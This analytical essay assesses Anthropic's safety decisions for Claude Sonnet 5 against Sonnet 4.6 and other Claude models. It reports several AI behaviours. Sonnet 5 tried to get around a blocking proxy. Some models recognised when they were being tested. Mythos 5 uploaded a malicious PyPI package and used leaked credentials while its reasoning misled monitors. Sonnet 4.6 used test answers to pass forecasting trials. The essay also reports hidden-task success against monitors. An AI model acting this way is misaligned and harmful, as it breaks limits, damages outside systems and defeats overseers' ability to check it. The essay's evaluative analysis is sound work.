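Anthropic points out that Sonnet 5 is significantly less capable than several other Claude models, including some on general release. Its success rate was near zero in tests of whether it could carry out hidden actions undetected. Anthropic saw nothing more concerning during training than it had with earlier models. Automated monitoring of Anthropic's internal use of the model found no openly malicious actions, no long-term deception and no sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on tests.

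In rare cases during internal use, Sonnet 5 tried to get around a network proxy that blocked certain websites. Earlier models had done similar things, and Anthropic does not consider occasional attempts like these a significant risk when the model is only trying to complete its task.

Anthropic gives two limits to this evidence. Its staff had used Sonnet 5 only on a small scale, so the monitoring had fewer chances to catch rare behaviour. References to being tested were also significantly more common from Sonnet 5 than from earlier models, and its internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use. A model that can detect a test might behave better during it than in real use.

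Anthropic's main response to the model's awareness of being tested was to run some of the alignment tests in real computing environments with its own code, basing them on real sessions that offered particularly good opportunities to undermine the company. Anthropic thinks this awareness probably did not significantly undermine its overall conclusions. That may be right, but test awareness and the lack of data from real use make each other worse, because the obvious remedy when a model can recognise tests is to examine its behaviour in real use, and Anthropic had little of that to examine.

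Sonnet 5's near-zero success rate at hidden actions is probably the strongest part of the case, though it too depends on how hard Anthropic tried to bring out the ability. Anthropic found that optimising the prompts or training on successful attempts improved Mythos 5's performance. The risk assessment for Sonnet 5 mentions no similar effort.

### Does the comparison hold?

Anthropic can use its risk assessment of a stronger model to judge a new one if that assessment was correct and the new model is weaker in every relevant respect. For automated research, capability is nearly all that matters, and Sonnet 5 is clearly less capable than Mythos 5.

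The risk from misalignment also depends on how a model tends to behave. Anthropic says that Sonnet 5 is less aligned than the stronger recent Opus and Mythos models, though not by enough to be significantly more concerning. Its conclusion therefore relies on lower capability making up for somewhat worse behaviour. That is plausible for a model that almost never avoids detection, but it doesn't follow simply from Sonnet 5 being weaker.

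The question of whether Anthropic had assessed the stronger models correctly became more serious a month after the release. On 30 July, the company disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. As Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains, an outside partner's misconfigured test environment had left the models connected to the internet. The models were also intentionally run without their usual cyber safeguards.

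Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026. It identifies the models involved in the four incidents as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, an early version of Opus 4.6 and an internal research model. Sonnet 5 is not among them. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

The Mythos 5 incident worried Anthropic most. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Mythos 5 then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to access a security company's database. The model had been told that the exercise was a simulation without internet access, and it repeatedly wrote that it believed this, despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet.

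In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. It now blames them instead on reckless behaviour and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It found no attempts to evade oversight and no goals beyond the assigned tasks, but it admits that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment this severe.

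That weakens the case for Sonnet 5, because Anthropic relied on the same general type of testing and monitoring. When Anthropic later tried new monitors that read a model's reasoning, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. A clean monitoring record is less reassuring if a model's reasoning can mislead the monitor.

The incidents do less to weaken the comparison itself. If the stronger models were riskier than Anthropic thought, the claim that Sonnet 5 adds little to the total risk becomes more plausible, though the total is less likely to be very low. In its August 2026 Risk Report, which covers its models as of 15 July, including Sonnet 5, Anthropic revised the total to "low" and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosures.

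The change was cautious. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating. Anthropic also kept its finding on automated research, and in September it gave the same two grounds for Mythos 5.1. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently, with access to Anthropic's employees and to transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred.

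## How does the decision compare with those for Sonnet 4.6 and other Claude models?

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February 2026, a week before version 3.0 of its policy took effect. Its system card states several times that Anthropic deployed the model under the ASL-3 Standard, and reports that the Responsible Scaling Officer found ASL-3 safeguards appropriate for weapons risk. Anthropic revised the card on 6 March, under the new policy, but only to update some web search scores and fix formatting, so the stated safety level did not change.

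Despite the different wording, Anthropic reached the two decisions in much the same way. Each time, it had already assessed a stronger model, ran only automated tests for weapons risk, and argued mainly by comparing the new model with the stronger one. The questions it had to answer changed more than its method did.

### The preliminary assessment

Under the old policy, the amount of testing depended on whether a new model was "notably more capable" than one Anthropic had already assessed. Under the definition quoted in the Sonnet 4.5 card, a model qualified if it improved enough on automated tests in risky areas, which meant at least four times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.

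Anthropic decided that Sonnet 4.6 was not notably more capable than Opus 4.6, so it did only a preliminary assessment. It ran automated tests for ASL-3 and for the next level, ASL-4, and compared the results with those of Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which all had ASL-3 safeguards. It ran no uplift trials or expert red-teaming, and it skipped the testing by outside government partners that it had arranged for earlier models.

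Opus 4.5, a frontier model, got much more scrutiny than Sonnet 5. One internal team wrote a report on the model's capabilities, and another independently criticised the report. Anthropic also consulted outside experts, and the RSO and the chief executive made the decision together. For Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic mentions only the RSO. Anthropic therefore already used a lighter process for its mid-range models before version 3 of the policy.

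Anthropic wrote of the February comparison that Sonnet 4.6 performed at or below the level of Opus 4.6. That is mostly right, but Sonnet 4.6 did better on one of the long virology tasks (0.84 against 0.79) and slightly better on the kernel task. It also solved slightly more of 45 hard software problems, with an average of 21.7, just below the threshold of 22.5.

Anthropic also claimed that Sonnet 4.6 did worse than earlier models on every weapons test, but its own results contradict this. On a set of questions about engineering harmless organisms, for example, Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.593, compared with 0.524 for Opus 4.5. These errors wouldn't have changed the AI Safety Level, because all the models compared had the same one.

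### The gray zone

The harder question in February was whether Sonnet 4.6 could automate research. A model reached the old threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. Anthropic had a set of tests meant to rule this out, but it reported that Sonnet 4.6 scored too high on most of them to rule it out easily.

Anthropic still believed that Sonnet 4.6 fell short of the threshold, partly because it doubted that the model could solve problems coherently and work with other people as a research engineer does. But Anthropic said it was in a "gray zone", where it could not cleanly rule the threshold out and did not know how far away the threshold was. It thought that models with very effective scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, might be close.

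Anthropic adopted the measures for AI R&D-4 without finding that the model had crossed that threshold. The measures were to protect the model's weights under the ASL-3 Security Standard and to publish a case identifying the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them to an acceptable level. Anthropic had already published such a case for Opus 4.6, and it added a short one for Sonnet 4.6. It argued that Sonnet 4.6 was less capable of sabotage than Opus 4.6, had similar alignment, and was subject to the same monitoring and security.

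As with CB-1 and Sonnet 5, this was sensible, because Anthropic already had the safeguards and lost little by assuming that it needed them.

In June, Anthropic no longer saw a gray zone and determined that the threat model for automated research did not apply to Sonnet 5. But on the five research tasks that the two models share, Sonnet 5 passed and missed the same February thresholds as Sonnet 4.6. The threshold for the threat model had become much harder to reach. In February, Anthropic asked whether a model could replace one junior researcher, and in June it asked whether its models could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

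Sonnet 5 would therefore probably have raised the same doubt as Sonnet 4.6 under the old wording. That doesn't make the June decision wrong, since the new threshold is closer to the harm that Anthropic is worried about. But most of the difference between the doubt about Sonnet 4.6 and the lack of doubt about Sonnet 5 comes from the new definition, which a reader could easily mistake for an improvement in the evidence.

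For misalignment, the February comparison of Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6 was stronger than the comparison of Sonnet 5 with more capable models. Anthropic had tested Sonnet 4.6 somewhat less extensively than Opus 4.6, but it had trained the two models in similar ways and thought them similarly aligned, so lower capability was enough to show that Sonnet 4.6 added no new risk. Sonnet 5 was less well aligned than the more capable models, so its lower capability also had to offset that difference.

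### The two decisions side by side

| | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy version in force | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Form of the decision | ASL-3 Standard | Findings on four threat models, no ASL |
| Reference model | Opus 4.6 | Mythos 5 for automated research, Opus 4.8 for new weapons, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 for misalignment |
| Tests omitted | Uplift trials, expert red-teaming, government testing | Uplift trials, expert red-teaming, staff survey, capability index |
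| Weapons safeguards | ASL-3 | Equal to or stronger than "historical ASL-3 protections" |
| Long virology task 1 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.89 | above 0.80 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.397 | 0.45 |
| Evading DNA synthesis screening | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Kernel, best speed-up | 222.5× | 284.52× |
| Forecasting error (lower is better) | 5.70 | 5.80 |
| Language model training, average speed-up | 16.53× (old method) | 26.49× (new method) |
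| Four-legged robot, highest score | 18.72 | 19.94 |
| Compiler, complex tests passed | 67.27% | 76.1% |

Anthropic used a corrected version of the training task for Sonnet 5, so the scores are not comparable and Sonnet 5's higher score doesn't show that it is better at the task. Anthropic says it changed the weapons tests only to keep them working with its current tools.

In two forecasting trials, Sonnet 4.6 scored below 5.3, low enough to pass, but Anthropic threw out both results after reading the transcripts and finding that the model had used the test answers. This is a good argument for reading transcripts, since the scores alone would have wrongly shown that Sonnet 4.6 passed.

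Sonnet 5 is the stronger model overall, but it did slightly worse at forecasting and on the first virology task.

Anthropic has replaced the tests it used in February for the higher weapons threshold, CB-2, so Sonnet 4.6's results from then can't be compared directly with Sonnet 5's. However, Anthropic also ran the newer RNA test on Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 5 was slightly better at predicting how sequences would score but worse at designing a high-scoring one. Design is the more worrying skill for new weapons, so this supports the view that Sonnet 5 is no closer to CB-2 than Sonnet 4.6.

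### Sonnet 5 under the February thresholds

Anthropic did not say which level Sonnet 5 would have received under the old rules, but its scores allow a fairly confident inference.

In February, Anthropic treated a score above 0.80 on a long virology task as a reason to apply ASL-3, and a score below 0.50 as a reason to rule it out. Scores in between called for more evaluation. Sonnet 5 scored 0.79 on the first such task, which is in that middle range, and passed the second. On the virology questions with images, it scored 0.45, about twice the threshold of 0.221, which was the expert average. On DNA screening, it succeeded for five of the ten pathogens, but the threshold required all ten.

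Sonnet 5 would therefore have passed two thresholds, missed one and fallen in the middle zone on another. It would almost certainly have received ASL-3 anyway. Opus 4.6 also scored 0.79 on the first virology task and had ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic also applied ASL-3 as a precaution when it could not rule out the danger, and these scores do not come close to ruling it out.

The same comparison cannot be made for ASL-4, because Anthropic relied heavily on six computational biology tasks for that level and reported no results on them for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 4.6 passed the lower threshold on three of the six, which Anthropic did not count as crossing the threshold for the whole test.

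Anthropic's claim that Sonnet 4.6 passed the ASL-3 thresholds on all three tests appears to be wrong for one of them. On the screening test, the model succeeded for only three of ten pathogens. Anthropic also defined a "high concern" threshold, which a model reaches by evading every screening method for at least one pathogen, but it does not report that Sonnet 4.6 did this. The apparent mistake made Sonnet 4.6 look more dangerous and did not affect the outcome. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic stated that the model had missed the threshold.

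### Other Claude models

The table below gives the main outcomes that Anthropic has reported for other models, in its system cards and on the Transparency Hub.

| Model | Rules | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 | Before version 3 | ASL-3 as a precaution |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Before version 3 | ASL-3 as a precaution |
| Opus 4.5 | Before version 3 | ASL-3; next thresholds not crossed |
| Opus 4.6 | Before version 3 | ASL-3 |
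| Mythos Preview | Version 3 | Alignment risk "very low", but higher than for earlier models |
| Opus 4.8 | Version 3 | Limited uplift for new weapons; automated research threshold not crossed |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Version 3 | Automated research threshold not crossed; alignment risk "very low" |
| Opus 5 | Version 3 | ASL-3 protections; CB-1 but not CB-2 |
| Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Version 3 | ASL-3 protections; CB-1 but not CB-2; alignment risk "low" |
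| Opus 5.5 | Version 3 | ASL-3 protections; CB-1 but not CB-2; alignment risk "low" |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Version 3 | Same weapons protections as Opus 5; CB-1 but not CB-2; alignment risk "low" |
| Haiku 5.5 | Version 3 | Same weapons protections as Opus 5; CB-1 but not CB-2; alignment risk "low" |

Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic evaluated under version 3, according to hugobowne's *Section 2*, an online summary of the relevant part of the Mythos Preview system card. Sonnet 5 was therefore not the first to go through the new process.

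On the Hub, Anthropic still mentions ASL-3 protections for the newer Opus, Fable and Mythos models, but not for Sonnet 5.5, which has the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5. Sonnet 5 is therefore not the only model without the label.

Anthropic has also handled doubt about known weapons in much the same way across models. In September 2025, it wrote that it had not determined whether Opus 4, Opus 4.1 or Sonnet 4.5 had definitely passed the capability threshold for ASL-3, but had applied the protections because it couldn't rule the risk out. In June 2026, it gave nearly the same reason for treating Sonnet 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. More than a year of testing had not settled the question, but Anthropic's actions no longer depended on the answer.

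The new policy did change what readers could hold Anthropic to. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads it as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can revise it at any time. He still expects the ASL-3 measures to continue across Anthropic's models, and the company has so far kept them for later releases.

The more important distinction now is whether a model has Anthropic's broader biology safeguards. Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 have them, while Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 do not. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz asks why Fable 5 needs stricter biology filters than Opus 5, when Opus 5 looks marginally better at virology than Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5. He reports Anthropic's explanation that Opus 5 wastes effort checking its own work and misjudges how much a task requires.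 That may be true, but the choice of safeguards then depends on a judgement that outsiders cannot easily check. Sonnet 5 is an easier case because it scored well below Mythos 5 on virology.

### From "very low" to "low"

In July, Anthropic wrote that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties and compared it with Fable 5, whose alignment risk it had rated "very low". In September, it rated Opus 5.5's alignment risk "low". The difference reflects the August revision that followed the cybersecurity incidents, so it doesn't show that Opus 5.5 is more dangerous.

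Anthropic built scenarios to tempt models into breaking out of restricted computer environments. The newer model, Opus 5.5, tried to cross a boundary in only 1.5% of them. Anthropic rated all these attempts as low severity and thinks recent changes to training had a strong effect.

The ratings are also too coarse to rank models. Anthropic rates both Opus 5.5 and the much weaker Haiku 5.5 "low". In one test, each model had to carry out a hidden task while a monitor could see its actions but not its reasoning. Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time and Haiku 5.5 6%. When the monitor could also see the reasoning, as it can in Anthropic's actual monitoring, it caught both models almost every time.

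Sonnet 5's "very low" is therefore best read as a rating from before the incidents, not as evidence that it is safer than Haiku 5.5. The one real difference between Sonnet 5 and its successor is that Sonnet 5.5, with its reasoning hidden, carried out hidden tasks more often. The argument that a mid-range model is too weak to hide its actions was fairly strong in June, but it will weaken if this increase continues.

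### How sound was the Opus 4.6 decision?

Anthropic set Sonnet 4.6's AI Safety Level by reference to Opus 4.6, so any weakness in the Opus 4.6 assessment carried over. Anthropic referred to "limited evidence" on whether Opus 4.6 had reached AI R&D-4.

Opus 4.5 had already roughly reached the scores Anthropic used for an easy rule-out, so Anthropic also relied on staff impressions and a survey of 18 heavy users, none of whom thought the model could fully automate a junior research role. For Opus 4.6, as METR later complained, Anthropic again depended mainly on a staff survey.

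Mowshowitz makes a similar objection in his review of Opus 5, a later model. He writes that the autonomy tests are fully saturated, meaning that models score too high for the tests to be informative, that Anthropic is "going on vibes", and that he sees no sign of a fix. The objection applies at least as well to Opus 4.6, and through it to Sonnet 4.6.

In *Claude Sonnet 5 Is Not Frontier But Has Its Uses*, Mowshowitz argues that the existence of stronger models limits how dangerous Sonnet 5 could be, and that its threat tests mostly help show where it falls between Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos 5. He allows that a faster, cheaper model could matter in itself, but thinks this would be worrying only in an unusual case. On this view, judging one model by another is reasonable, and the weak point is the evidence about the strongest model.

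That seems right, and it means the quality of the frontier assessments matters more than anything Anthropic could have added to the Sonnet 5 tests. Anthropic warned in the Opus 4.5 card that it might have to rely more on expert judgement, as it already did for weapons. It has since produced at least one harder test, which uses real engineering problems that its staff had solved. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on it, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score 85%.

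This partly answers Mowshowitz, because models can still score higher on the test and it has a stated pass mark. Anthropic wrote the test and chose the pass mark itself, but METR's separate testing of Opus 5.5 was consistent with the conclusion. Anthropic reported no score on this test for Sonnet 4.6 or Sonnet 5.
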